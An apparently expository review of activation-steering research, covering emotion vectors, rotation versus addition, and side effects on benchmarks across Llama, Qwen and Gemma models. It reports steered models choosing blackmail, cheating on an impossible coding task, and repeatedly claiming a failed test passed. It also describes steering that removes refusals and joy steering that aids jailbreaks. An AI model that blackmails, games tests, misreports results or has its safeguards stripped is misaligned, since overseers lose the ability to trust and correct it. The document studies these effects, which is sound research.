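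The ordinary refusal direction is also nearly perpendicular to the plane of valence and arousal, at 86.5 degrees (cosine about 0.06), so steering within the plane barely moves the activation along the refusal direction. Emotion must therefore affect refusal mostly through the wording or through something in later layers that changes the decision.

### Could the same idea explain blackmail?

Lexical mediation was not designed to explain blackmail, and I don't think it can be extended to do so. A refusal often depends on the first few words, but the model decides whether to blackmail after a long passage of reasoning, and there is no short list of words that a blackmailer must use.

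The effects of different emotions are also hard to explain by pleasantness and intensity alone. Desperation and nervousness are both unpleasant and agitated, but adding desperation increased blackmail, and so did removing nervousness. Happiness and sadness both reduced blackmail, even though one is pleasant and the other unpleasant. Something more specific must matter, such as whether a person in that state would take a desperate risk or worry about doing wrong.

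Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that a model learns how people in different emotional states behave when it learns to predict stories and conversations. On their account, it uses the same knowledge when it plays an AI assistant, so the desperate vector makes it continue as a desperate character would. This explanation fits the blackmail transcripts well. It is also consistent with the model cheating without using emotional language, because desperate people don't always sound desperate.

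Steering could still affect the decision partly through what the model writes. Once the model has written that it has only minutes to live, it continues from that sentence, and a threat becomes a more natural next step. Researchers could test this by giving the steered model's reasoning to an unsteered copy just before the decision. If the copy chose blackmail about as often, the written reasoning would be enough to produce the effect. If it chose blackmail much less often, the vector would also be influencing the decision directly.

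### Joy, anger and trustworthiness

In *Psychological Steering in LLMs*, Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues (2025) introduced PsySET, a set of tests for models steered towards emotions or personality traits. They compared steering with prompts, fine-tuning and vectors on four models of 4 to 70 billion parameters. The table shows some results for Llama-3.1-8B. GPT-4o judged whether open-ended answers expressed the intended emotion and scored their quality from 1 to 5.

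| Method | Intended emotion | Fluency | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | – | 5.0 | 4.7 |
| Prompt with examples | 87% | 4.6 | 4.3 |
| Vector at two middle layers, strength 3 | 50% | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Vector at two middle layers, strength 5 | 75% | 4.3 | 3.9 |
| Vector at every layer, strength 0.55 | 73% | 4.5 | 4.0 |
| Vector at every layer, strength 0.80 | 92% | 2.4 | 1.7 |

Only the strongest vector produced text with the emotion more often than the prompt did, and that text was barely coherent. The researchers further tested only methods with a fluency score of at least 4, so incoherent text is unlikely to explain most of their later results.

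Banayeeanzade and colleagues tested the trustworthiness of Llama-3.1-8B when it was steered toward joy or anger. Joy made jailbreaks more successful, reduced refusals and increased stereotyping and bias. Anger made the model more toxic in its language but slightly better at protecting private information. The researchers think the privacy improvement came from shorter answers and more frequent refusals. With either emotion, the model was less likely to correct a false claim in a question and did worse at judging whether actions were ethical.

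Joyful prompts also weakened resistance to jailbreaks, so the vector is not the only cause. A cheerful tone seems to make this model more likely to go along with the user. This agrees with Anthropic's results on sycophancy and with the earlier experiment in which a happiness vector made LLaMA-2-Chat comply with harmful requests.

The PsySET result conflicts with that of Sun and colleagues, whose joy vector increased refusals in the same Llama model. Both teams used Reddit comments labeled by emotion, but Sun and colleagues used only the last token of each comment and edited every layer, while the best vectors in PsySET used all the tokens and edited two layers. The harmful requests also differed. Whether joy makes a model less safe therefore depends on which joy vector someone adds and to which layers.

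### Can the right mood improve reasoning?

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether emotion could improve a model's work in *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents*. Their method, E-STEER, uses a sparse autoencoder to find features for valence, arousal and dominance (how much control a person feels). They steered Qwen3-8B at one layer, with settings from −9 to +9 for each dimension, and scaled the edits to the length of the activation.

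Moderate settings generally gave the best scores on logic, coding and mathematics, and extreme settings the worst. Accuracy on logic questions rose from 57.5% in the neutral state to 60.7% with mildly positive valence. In gpt-oss-20b, it rose from 54.5% to 57.1%. Changing valence through the selected features made accuracy vary by 34% of its average, compared with 3% for random features, which is some evidence that the choice of features matters.

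The gains are less certain. Reliably detecting a difference of about 3 points takes roughly a thousand questions, and picking the best of several settings exaggerates the improvement. The model also had to answer within a length limit, and it produced a usable answer 33% more often with positive valence than with negative valence. If unfinished answers count as wrong, some of the apparent improvement in reasoning may come from finishing more answers within the limit. A test with a much higher limit would help to distinguish better reasoning from shorter answers.

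Sun, Li and colleagues see a parallel between the model's performance curves and psychologists' finding that people perform best at moderate arousal. But a curve that falls at both ends is weak evidence that the model's "mood" works like a person's, because too strong an edit can damage a model whatever the edit represents.

Slightly negative valence reduced the rate of harmful, biased or false outputs by 53%, and slightly low arousal reduced it by 22%. The arousal result broadly agrees with the finding, from a different method, that low arousal increases refusal. High dominance reduced the rate by 68%, but partly by making the model say it could not answer. In gpt-oss-20b, very confident or excited states could instead bypass the model's safeguards.

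The researchers also built a simple agent with one part that makes plans, another that decides whether to revise them and a third that carries them out. Steering it towards mildly high dominance raised its success rate by 28% over neutral, while mildly high arousal raised it by 17% and mildly negative valence by 16%. These are relative increases, so a 28% increase would take a success rate from 25% to 32%. Emotion affected planning and decisions most and tool use least. The best valence was negative for the agent but positive for logic questions.

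### Scores on standard tests

Few studies have scored emotion-steered models on standard tests of general ability. The main text of Anthropic's paper gives no MMLU, GSM8K or coding benchmark results under steering. The vectors that greatly change how often Claude blackmails and cheats might leave its other abilities intact, but the published results do not show whether they do.

Sun and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B on 500 mathematics problems and on IFEval while they changed its arousal.

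| Arousal steering | IFEval | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| −0.20 | 61.2% | 38.6% |
| −0.10 | 62.1% | 38.8% |
| 0 | 62.7% | 39.2% |
| +0.10 | 62.3% | 38.4% |
| +0.20 | 60.9% | 37.8% |

Every steered score is slightly lower than the unsteered one, but the differences are well within the margin of error of about 4 points per test. The table shows that mild steering does little harm, but steering at these strengths also has little effect on behaviour. The largest changes in refusal and sycophancy came at strengths of 0.30 and 0.45, and the table stops at 0.20.

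*On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports MMLU scores under steering with a vector that makes moral judgements more emotional. Stronger steering lowered the scores slightly, and the loss varied by task. However, the vector changes how a model judges moral questions, not its emotional state or tone.

The best evidence comes from Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues, because they tested ability at the steering strength that changed behaviour. When they subtracted the desperation or task-badness vector from Qwen3.6-27B at a strength of 0.25, scores on GSM8K, MMLU-Pro, IFEval and a test of declining unanswerable questions all stayed within 2 points of the unsteered model's. At 0.5, GSM8K fell by 5.8 points and MMLU-Pro by 3.7, while the other two scores stayed about the same.

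Besides causing those seemingly modest losses, an edit strong enough to cut cheating from 97% to zero largely removed the model's ability to notice failure. In 13 of 20 attempts at the impossible task, the model repeatedly reported that the test had passed, even straight after receiving a message that it had failed. It stopped cheating because it no longer recognised a problem to get round. A coding benchmark would not reveal this. On a solvable version of the same task, the model succeeded in all 20 attempts, so its belief that the test had passed was correct.

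## Does rotating activations do less damage than adding to them?

Adding an anger vector to an activation turns it towards anger and usually also makes it longer. Researchers who favour rotation think the turn produces the intended change in behaviour and the change in length causes some of the damage, so they turn the activation without changing its length. Vu and Nguyen introduced the best-known version, Angular Steering, in 2025. They tested it mainly on refusal but also on two pairs of emotions, one of which, anger and calm, is the example used below.

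### Why direction matters more than length

The attention part and the MLP read only a rescaled copy of each activation. Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 all make this copy with RMSNorm (root mean square normalisation). For an activation of n numbers:

Norm(h) = g · h/√((h₁² + h₂² + … + hₙ²)/n)

Here g is a list of multipliers, one for each number, that the model learns in training. Before multiplication by g, both (3, 4) and (30, 40) become (0.85, 1.13). An edit that only made an activation ten times longer would therefore not change the input to the attention part or the MLP.

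Length still matters because each part of the model adds its output to the original activation, so a longer activation is harder for later layers to change.

Vu and Nguyen avoid this complication by editing the rescaled copy just before it enters the attention part or the MLP. The version in the residual stream stays unedited, so they make the edit twice in every layer. Even if the rotated copy has the right length, it can be one that RMSNorm would never produce, because the multipliers in g stretch some directions more than others.

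### Choosing a plane

Rotating activations requires a plane to rotate them in. To find one for anger, Vu and Nguyen's method first computes the difference in mean activations between angry and calm examples at two points in every layer, which gives 56 candidate directions for a model with 28 layers. The first axis of the plane, b₁, is the candidate with the highest average cosine similarity to the others.

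The second axis comes from the first principal component of the candidates, c, which is the main way in which they differ from one another. Subtracting its overlap with b₁ makes the two axes perpendicular:

b₂ = c − (b₁·c)b₁, rescaled to length 1

If b₁ = (1, 0, 0) and c = (0.6, 0.8, 0), the subtraction leaves (0, 0.8, 0), and rescaling gives (0, 1, 0).

Vu and Nguyen reason that the anger direction changes from layer to layer, but each version should still represent anger, so a plane that contains these changes should contain little unrelated to anger. They acknowledge that this is a rule of thumb and may not suit every behaviour or model.

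To check that the plane matters, they tried to steer refusal in a plane made from two random directions, and five of six models barely responded. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the random edit was probably also much smaller. A rotation can change only the part of an activation that lies in the plane, and in a model with 3,584 numbers per activation, a random plane contains on average only 2/3,584 of the activation's squared length, or about 2.4% of its length. A second check, which kept b₁ and replaced only b₂ with a random direction, is more informative. Steering became weaker and less smooth in most models, so b₂ seems to contribute something.

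### Turning an activation to an angle

The part of the activation that lies in the plane is:

p = (b₁·h)b₁ + (b₂·h)b₂

Angular Steering removes this part and replaces it with one of the same length at the chosen angle θ:

h′ = h − p + ‖p‖(cos θ · b₁ + sin θ · b₂)

For example, let h = (3, 4, 12). The first two numbers are its components along b₁ and b₂, and the third stands for everything outside the plane. The in-plane part, (3, 4), has length 5.

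| Target angle | Result | Length |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | (3, 4, 12) | 13 |
| 0° (towards anger) | (5, 0, 12) | 13 |
| 90° | (0, 5, 12) | 13 |
| 180° (away from anger) | (−5, 0, 12) | 13 |

One advantage of rotation is that it limits the size of the edit, whereas the coefficient used in addition can grow without limit. Rotating by 370° is the same as rotating by 10°, and the edit can never be longer than twice the part of the activation that lies in the rotation plane. The same angle can also be used at every layer, even though activations differ in length.

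The same limit restricts what steering can achieve. In the example, the activation's cosine similarity with anger starts at 3/13, or 0.23, and can't rise above 5/13, or 0.38. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) makes this objection and reports that, in Gemma-2-9B, Angular Steering left other abilities intact but often failed to produce the intended behaviour.

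Rotating to 0° also reduces the second number from 4 to 0, so any information b₂ carries about something besides anger is lost. Adding an anger vector would have changed only the first number.

### Editing only some activations

Vu and Nguyen also offer an adaptive version, which edits an activation only if it already leans towards the feature:

h′ = h + m(‖p‖(cos θ · b₁ + sin θ · b₂) − p), where m = 1 if b₁·h > 0 and m = 0 otherwise

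Suppose the aim is to make a model calmer, and the target angle is 180°. The activation (3, 4, 12) leans towards anger, so it becomes (−5, 0, 12). The activation (−4, 3, 12) already leans towards calm, so it stays the same. This resembles conditional steering, except that the test applies separately to each token at each edit.

The adaptive version is better suited to removing a trait than to adding one. If someone used it to make calm text angry, it would skip the activations that lean towards calm, which most need to change. Pointing the first axis towards calm would solve this, because the test would then select those activations.

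The cut-off is also abrupt. With a target of 180°, (0.1, 5) becomes roughly (−5, 0), while (−0.1, 5) doesn't change, so two nearly identical activations end up far apart. Vu and Nguyen suggest that users could adjust the threshold, but any threshold has this problem. An edit that grew gradually as the activation pointed more towards anger would avoid it.

### Addition and ablation as rotations

In the first section's example, adding 2 along the first axis changed (3, 4) to (5, 4), which has a length of 6.4 and an angle of 39° from that axis. Shrinking this vector to its original length of 5 gives (3.9, 3.1), the same as turning (3, 4) by about 14° towards the axis. Ablation gives (0, 4), which is at 90° but has a length of 4. It matches the result of rotating (3, 4) to 90° only after it is rescaled to (0, 5).

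Vu and Nguyen call addition and ablation special cases of rotation in this sense. If RMSNorm comes right after the edit, the next part of the model receives the same input either way.

Addition and ablation can reach fewer angles than rotation. Ablation always leaves the activation at 90° to the steering direction. Addition can bring it close to 0° but never all the way, and the last few degrees require large additions. Bringing (3, 4) to 10° requires adding almost 20 to the first coordinate, which increases the activation's length from 5 to about 23.

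Adding a steering vector and then restoring the activation's length is equivalent to a rotation, but generally not to one in Vu and Nguyen's fixed plane. Addition turns an activation in the plane that contains both it and the steering direction, which is a different plane for each activation. For example, if the first number in (3, 4, 12) represents anger, adding 2 to it and then restoring the length of 13 gives about (4.8, 3.8, 11.5). The other two numbers shrink by about 4%. Angular Steering, in the plane of the first two numbers, doesn't change the 12 but can reduce the 4 to zero.

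Which edit does less harm therefore depends on what the second axis of the rotation plane represents. Vu and Nguyen found that text was more stable when they used a fixed plane than when they used a separate plane through each activation.

### Two tests on emotion

Vu and Nguyen tested happiness against sadness and anger against calm on everyday instructions from the Alpaca dataset. They moved the target angle around the circle in steps of 10° and scored the responses with EmoLLM, a language model trained to recognise emotion.

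The anger score was high from 0° to 50°, fell between 60° and 120°, and stayed low until 180°. It then rose and stayed high for the rest of the circle. Asked how it was feeling, the model steered to 0° said it was "absolutely fuming" at such a trivial question. At 90° it said it was frustrated, and at 140° it described profound peace. At 250° it complained more politely about a challenging day.

In the other test, 0° was the sad end of the circle. The happiness score rose gradually until 140° and stayed high before falling between 290° and 310°.

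Activations rotated to 80° and 280° have the same component along the first axis, since the cosine of both angles is 0.17. Yet in these results, happiness was still rising at 80° and apparently near its highest level at 280°. Only the component along the second axis differs, so that axis must affect the emotion too. This supports the idea that the plane captures more of the emotion than a single direction does. It also means that the angle doesn't simply measure how much of the emotion is present, which makes the effect of a given angle harder to predict.

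The tests are good evidence that rotation can change the emotional tone of a response, but they don't show that it does less damage than addition, because Vu and Nguyen didn't compare the two methods on emotion or measure general ability at these settings. They also describe the scores only in words, without naming the model. The quoted examples are easier cases than a recipe or a news summary would be, because a question about the model's feelings invites an emotional reply.

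### Does the formula change an activation's length?

Dang and Ngo (2026), in *Selective Steering*, argue with a proof that Angular Steering does not preserve the length of activations after all. They blame this for incoherent text, especially in small models.

The proof assumes that setting θ to 0° should leave the activation unchanged. It then shows that the formula usually changes the activation even at 0°, and concludes that the activation's length must change too. That doesn't follow, because different vectors can have the same length. For example, the formula turns an in-plane part of (3, 4) into (5, 0), and both have length 5.

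The same is true of the whole activation. If q is the part outside the plane, then q is perpendicular to p, and Pythagoras's theorem gives:

‖h‖² = ‖q‖² + ‖p‖²

The formula keeps q and replaces p with a vector of the same length, so the total squared length stays the same. For (3, 4, 12), it is 144 + 25 = 169 before and after. Dang and Ngo use the same reasoning to prove that their own formula preserves length. Nguyen and colleagues also say that Angular Steering preserves length.

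The misunderstanding seems to come from what 0° means. In Vu and Nguyen's formula it means "turn to the first axis", but Dang and Ngo read it as "don't turn". Their own method turns each activation by an angle φ from wherever it started. If x and y are its positions along the two axes:

(x, y) → (x cos φ − y sin φ, x sin φ + y cos φ)

Vu and Nguyen also include this formula, but they prefer to rotate activations to a target angle. The choice matters when activations start at different angles. The table shows one activation at 53°, which leans towards anger, and one at 143°, which leans towards calm.

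| Starting point | Turned to 0° | Turned by −53° |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | (5, 0) | (5, 0) |
| (−4, 3) | (5, 0) | (0, 5) |

Rotating both activations to the same angle sends them to the same point in the plane. If one came from an insult and the other from an apology, later layers could no longer use this plane to distinguish them. Rotating both by the same angle keeps them 90° apart, and rotating them back would restore both.

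Turning every activation by the same angle can't push them all towards the same emotion. A turn of 180° would make angry activations calm and calm ones angry. Someone who wants a uniformly calm reply has a reason to turn activations to a fixed angle instead. Someone who wants to shift the tone but keep the contrasts within a text might prefer to turn them by an angle.

Dang and Ngo also ran an experiment meant to isolate the effect of preserving length. They applied both formulas to the same layers with the same angle, and their own controlled refusal far better. Both formulas preserve length, so something else must explain the gap. The same angle means different things in the two formulas. At 90°, one sends (3, 4) to (0, 5), and the other sends it to (−4, 3). Dang and Ngo had chosen the angle that worked best for their own formula, so it may have been the wrong setting for the other.

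Their method could still be better, and its benchmark scores held up well. One possible reason is that it keeps different activations apart, but testing this would require tuning the angle separately for each formula.

### Which layers to steer

Dang and Ngo's other proposal is to steer only some layers. At each layer, they average the activations for the two sets of examples and measure how far each average extends along a shared direction d. They steer the layer only if one average is positive and the other negative:

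(d · mean of set A) × (d · mean of set B) < 0

If angry examples average +3 at some layer and calm ones average −2, the product is −6, so the method steers that layer. If the averages are +9 and +1, the product is +9, so the method doesn't steer that layer.

The second layer separates the two emotions more widely, with a gap of 8 compared with 5, so the rule doesn't pick the layers with the largest gap. It still makes some sense for rotation, because a rotation turns activations about zero. When the averages lie on opposite sides of zero, the two groups point in opposite directions along d. But the rule could skip a useful layer if every activation there contained the same large amount of d for reasons unrelated to anger.

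Dang and Ngo found that in Qwen2.5-7B, activations for harmful and harmless prompts overlapped near zero in early layers, moved to opposite sides in the middle layers, and remained apart, though less clearly, in late layers. They argue that steering early layers disturbs other information for little benefit, because the feature being steered has hardly formed there.

They tested the rule on refusal in three models, comparing it with steering every layer, a random half, the first half or the second half. Their rule gave the strongest control in all three. But they again chose the angle that worked best with their rule and used it for the alternatives too. Steering twice as many layers may need a smaller angle, so the comparison probably exaggerates the rule's advantage. The failure of steering the early layers is more convincing, because it fits the separate finding that the two kinds of prompt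 are hard to tell apart in those layers. None of these experiments involved emotion, so it isn't known whether the rule would select good layers for anger.

### Separating the effects of angle and length

Aparin and Gaintseva tested the case for rotation most directly, by separately varying the angle and length of the activations in the seven models they had used for their probes. They edited the residual stream at one layer, three-quarters of the way through each model, to steer truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity. They did not test refusal or individual emotions such as anger.

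The probes had found concepts mostly in an activation's direction, even in Gemma-2-9B, whose activations varied far more in length from one text to another. Aparin and Gaintseva then compared rotation with a form of addition that gives every activation the same cosine similarity with the steering direction. If an activation has length r and starts with a cosine similarity of c, reaching a target of γ requires adding:

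α = r(γ√(1 − c²)/√(1 − γ²) − c)

The vector (3, 4) has r = 5 and c = 0.6. Adding about 2.33 to the first coordinate raises c to 0.8 and gives (5.33, 4). Rotating to the same target gives (4, 3). Both results point in the same direction, but the first has length 6.67 and the second still has length 5.

At low strengths, the two methods performed about equally well. At high strengths, both changed the target behaviour by a similar amount on average, but addition usually did less damage, with much lower perplexity and higher MMLU scores. Keeping the activations' length fixed, as rotation does, therefore made strong steering more harmful in this comparison.

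To confirm that length was responsible, Aparin and Gaintseva rotated each activation to a fixed target and then multiplied its length by 0.9, 1, 1.1 or 1.2. The table compares unchanged length with a 20% increase. Perplexity is measured on ordinary Wikipedia text and given as a multiple of the unsteered model's. The improvement in target behaviour is an average across the concepts, with length unchanged.

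| Target cosine | Improvement in target behaviour | Perplexity, same length | Perplexity, 20% longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.6 points | 1.10× | 1.12× |
| 0.3 | 6.0 | 1.71× | 1.69× |
| 0.5 | 6.7 | 7.98× | 6.21× |
| 0.7 | 3.5 | 151.8× | 83.5× |

At the highest strength, the extra length cut perplexity about 1.8-fold and gave the lowest perplexity in all 70 data splits. But perplexity still rose 83-fold, so the model was badly damaged. The highest strength also improved the target behaviour less than moderate strengths did, so there is little reason to use it. At a target of 0.3, which gave most of the available improvement, the extra length made almost no difference.

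Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that an activation must be long enough to hold both the steered concept and everything else the model is tracking. In the example, rotation shrinks the second number from 4 to 3, while addition leaves it at 4.

That can't be the whole explanation, because the next layer rescales both activations and so gets the same input from each. Length can matter only later, when layers add their outputs to the residual stream. If strong steering makes those outputs worse, they would make up a smaller share of a longer activation. So the result may not apply to Vu and Nguyen's method, which edits the rescaled copies rather than the residual stream.

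In another comparison, the researchers added the same vector to every token's activation, and restoring the original length afterwards made little difference to perplexity. Rotating every activation by the same angle also preserved length, but it raised perplexity far more at high strengths. All three methods had the same average cosine similarity with the steering direction, so the damage depends on how the rotation is spread across tokens as well as on length.

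One possible reason is that the first token's activation is often much longer than the others in Llama and Qwen models. Adding a vector of length 2 can turn an activation of length 5 by up to 24°, but it can turn one of length 500 by only about 0.2°. Addition barely changes the direction of the first token's activation, while rotation turns it as far as the rest. Many attention heads direct spare attention to this token, so turning its activation could affect the whole text. The study didn't test this explanation, but an experiment could test it by rotating the activations of every token except the first.

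### Later methods and outside tests

Aparin and Gaintseva also rotated the part of the activation outside the steering direction, while keeping the activation's length and its angle to the steering direction fixed. Rotating this part by 0.2 radians, or about 11°, raised perplexity by 22% to 23%. Side effects therefore depend partly on changes to the rest of the activation, which can occur even when the length and angle are fixed.

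Nguyen and colleagues designed a method called COAST to address this. Among all the activations with the right length and the right cosine similarity to the target, it looks for the one with the lowest cost:

cost = (h′ − h)ᵀΣ(h′ − h)

The matrix Σ describes how far ordinary activations extend in each direction. If they typically extend twice as far along one axis as along another, a change along the first is penalized four times as heavily as an equal change along the second. The method therefore favors edits that make smaller changes in the directions the model uses most. If all directions were penalized equally, the best edit would be the shortest rotation towards the target.

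In Qwen2.5-14B, benchmark accuracy was lower when the cost was higher, with correlations stronger than −0.9. This alone doesn't establish that the cost measures the right thing, because stronger steering would probably raise the cost and lower accuracy anyway. The better evidence is that COAST's accuracy was up to 20% higher than addition's when both changed the target behaviour equally.

Other methods combine rotation with a test of whether to steer. Spherical Steering (You and colleagues, 2026) rotates an activation directly towards the steering direction. According to *Steering Geometry* (2026), it does this only if the activation points far enough towards the opposite direction.

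This makes it hard to tell whether any benefit comes from the rotation or from leaving other activations alone. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) warns of this problem in some of its own results, because it tried the rotation only with such a test. *How to Tame a Multi-Headed Hydra?* (2026) makes a closer comparison between rotation and a matched form of addition, using each to defend models against harmful requests. Both methods left harmless activations largely in place, and rotation defended better.

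Angular Steering did less well in *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which used it to control how readily three models agreed with a user's mistaken opinion. Its best settings increased such agreement by 13.2 percentage points, averaged over three datasets per model, but reduced it by only 2.0. Ordinary addition increased it by 11.4 points and reduced it by 13.2.

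Chen and colleagues also report a correlation of −0.29 between the angle and the behaviour, and conclude that the angle had no consistent effect. Correlation is a poor measure of an angle's effect, because a behaviour that rises over half the circle and falls over the other half can have a correlation near zero even when the angle controls it perfectly. It is more worrying that changing the angle had little effect in Llama, and that opposite angles produced similar behaviour in Gemma. Chen and colleagues were promoting a rival method, and a different plane might have worked better. Still, finding a plane that works for refusal or anger evidently doesn't guarantee that the same procedure will work for another behaviour.

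## Does general performance survive across model families and sizes?

A steering method that works well on one model may damage another, and many studies test only one or two models. The broader comparisons cover the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral families at sizes from 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. In these comparisons, steered models often keep their general ability, but it can drop suddenly, and the drops don't always occur in the smallest models.

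### Rotation on six models

Vu and Nguyen tested rotation on Qwen2.5 models of 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, Llama 3 models of 3 and 8 billion, and Gemma-2-9B. They steered refusal with the adaptive rule, which edits an activation only if it already leans towards refusal, and moved the target angle around the circle in steps of 10°. At each angle, they gave every model six 100-question tests: MMLU, GSM8K, TruthfulQA, ARC, and the common-sense tests WinoGrande and HellaSwag.

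Five of the six models scored close to their unsteered versions at all 36 steering angles. Steered models often scored higher than unsteered ones, but with so many angles and only 100 questions per test, chance alone would produce many apparent gains.

Qwen2.5-3B was the exception, with scores that fell on every test at angles between 160° and 280°. Part of the fall on GSM8K came from formatting, because the model often reached the right answer but didn't present it in the expected form. It scored higher under a looser rule that accepts the last number in the response as the answer.

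These results may be due more to the adaptive rule than to rotation. On average, activations for harmless prompts point away from refusal, so the rule probably skips many of the activations for a maths question.

Without the rule, the two 3B models often wrote incoherent text across a wide part of the circle, while the four larger models stayed coherent. The prompts were in English, but Llama-3.2-3B produced refusal phrases in various languages and Qwen2.5-3B produced them mainly in Chinese. Vu and Nguyen report no benchmark scores for steering without the rule.

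All their benchmark runs steered refusal, so they don't show whether a model rotated towards anger can still do arithmetic.

The plane of rotation matters in both large and small models. Vu and Nguyen also rotated each activation in the plane containing that activation and the refusal direction. Benchmark scores dropped sharply at most angles and recovered only near 90°, where rotation resembles ablation. The table shows the highest perplexity across all angles.

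| Model | Unsteered | Fixed plane | Plane through each activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3.6 | 4.0 | 56.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.6 | 2.7 | 33.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 3.2 | 6.0 | 13.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 15.0 | 17.2 | 33.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14.9 | 15.7 | 62.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.2 | 2.3 | 35.1 |

In the last column, the peak falls with model size for Qwen but rises for Llama. In the fixed plane, the 14B model had the largest increase. Each figure is the worst result across 36 angles, so small differences are unreliable, but these results don't suggest that larger models are always safer to steer.

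### A less favourable comparison

Dang and Ngo tested eight models from the same three families, including smaller ones. They also steered refusal, running each method at the setting that most often made the model answer harmful requests. The table averages the models' scores on five 100-question tests: ARC, GSM8K, MMLU, TruthfulQA and WinoGrande.

| Model | Unsteered | Ablation | Rotation without the rule | Adaptive rotation |
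|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 37.6% | 37.0% | 8.2% | 35.6% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 59.2% | 55.2% | 14.0% | 57.6% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 57.6% | 59.0% | 0.2% | 20.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 61.0% | 59.2% | 26.8% | 61.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 68.4% | 66.2% | 0.2% | 59.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 73.2% | 72.0% | 62.6% | 68.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.8% | 67.6% | 50.0% | 67.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 77.4% | 77.4% | 0.0% | 77.4% |

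Rotation without the adaptive rule damaged every model tested. On Gemma-2-9B, it cut the GSM8K score from 93% to 0%, while adaptive rotation kept it at 93%. But adaptive rotation failed on Gemma-2-2B, where the score fell from 70% to 8%.

The zeros suggest broken output rather than lost knowledge. Each WinoGrande question has two options, so guessing would get about half of them right. A score of zero means the model almost never gave an answer the scoring program could use.

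The zeros for Gemma-2-9B also seem inconsistent with Vu and Nguyen's report that models of 7 to 14 billion parameters stayed coherent without the rule. A difference in the code may explain this. Gemma 2 models normalise activations both before and after the attention and MLP blocks, and Vu and Nguyen edit only the activations normalised before each block. Code that edited both sets would steer Gemma much more strongly than the other families. Dang and Ngo don't report checking for this.

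Their scores for ordinary addition are also doubtful, because on six of the eight models they match the scores for rotation without the rule on all five tests. On Llama-3.1-8B, for example, both methods scored 61%, 64%, 51%, 39% and 35%. Two separate edits would be very unlikely to match this exactly, so it is safer to count each matching pair of rows as one measurement.

A likely explanation is that the researchers implemented addition as a rotation, in which case the table gives little independent evidence about whether addition or rotation does more damage. Vu and Nguyen's comparison contains a similar coincidence, in which one harmfulness classifier gave addition and adaptive rotation identical scores on all six models.

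Ablation did little harm to general performance on any model, but it may also have barely steered some of them. In Vu and Nguyen's tests, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B refused harmful requests about as often after ablation as before, while Qwen2.5-7B's refusal rate fell from 97% to 6%. Dang and Ngo found that ablation lowered Qwen2.5-7B's average score by only about a point, so it may greatly reduce that model's refusals with little loss of ability.

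### Side effects in three families

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, looked beyond standard tests of ability. They applied five steering methods to Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, with the aim of making the models answer harmful requests, hallucinate less or show less bias. They then measured how much everything else changed, across 17 datasets. Their summary measure, which they call entanglement, is:

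entanglement = √(average of the squared changes in the other scores)

If three scores don't change and a fourth changes by 20 points, entanglement is √(400/4), or 10 points. Squaring gives large changes extra weight. It also ignores whether a score rose or fell, so an improvement counts as much as a loss of the same size.

Entanglement stayed below 2% for reasoning in all three models. It was highest for social behaviours, such as flattering the user, and for moral and political judgements, where it exceeded 10% in Llama and reached about 5% in the other two. Models consistently became more sycophantic and more likely to prolong conversations when steered to answer harmful requests.

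Other side effects depended on the model, so those found in one family don't reliably predict those in another. Steering models to answer harmful requests made Llama's moral judgement much worse but hardly changed Qwen's. Steering against one kind of hallucination moved Gemma's political answers to the left and Llama's to the right.

The reasoning result is less reassuring than it looks because Siu and colleagues discarded steering directions that strongly changed the model's predictions on everyday instructions. Without this filter, entanglement rose sharply in most cases and often more than doubled. Both reasoning tests were also multiple choice. One of them, GPQA, has expert-level questions on which models this small probably score not far above guessing, so steering could not lower their scores much.

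The pattern was similar in Qwen models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Steering towards harmfulness affected social behaviours the most at every size.

Benchmark scores are generally stable under steering, but TruthfulQA is a partial exception. Arditi and colleagues' ablation of refusal hardly changed most scores, but Siu and colleagues note that it affected TruthfulQA. In Dang and Ngo's tests, adaptive rotation cut TruthfulQA from 63% to 47% in a 7B Qwen model, even though that model's ARC and MMLU scores rose slightly, and from 60% to 34% in a 3B Qwen model. It left TruthfulQA almost unchanged in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B.

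One plausible reason for the fall in TruthfulQA scores is that many of the questions involve conspiracy theories, stereotypes and other misinformation, and a model steered away from refusing may also be less likely to reject false claims. If so, TruthfulQA partly measures the behaviour being steered, and a lower score doesn't necessarily mean that the model knows less.

### Sentiment in summaries

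*Beyond Multiple Choice* (Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian, 2025) covers the widest range of sizes, with 13 models from the Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families, ranging from 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. The researchers steered each model while it summarised conversations, news articles and scientific papers, usually 250 texts per setting. One vector made the summaries more positive or negative, and others changed their topic, reading level or toxicity.

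Summaries are a useful test because they have to match a source. The researchers measured repetition and perplexity, and compared each summary with a reference written in advance. In Llama 3 8B, these measures were stable under sentiment steering at strengths between −1.5 and 1.5. Steering at strengths above 2 or below −2 substantially reduced quality in every model.

Strong steering made the model invent facts to suit the requested tone, such as happy events that weren't in the article. Even stronger steering made it repeat words related to that tone. The invented facts are arguably the more serious problem, since a fluent summary that contains them could easily mislead a reader, and a perplexity score might not detect them.

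Toxicity was harder to add than sentiment, probably because safety training suppresses it. In Llama 3 8B, toxic language appeared only at a steering strength of about 2 or more, but quality began to fall above 1. So the strength at which a model breaks down can depend on the steering direction.

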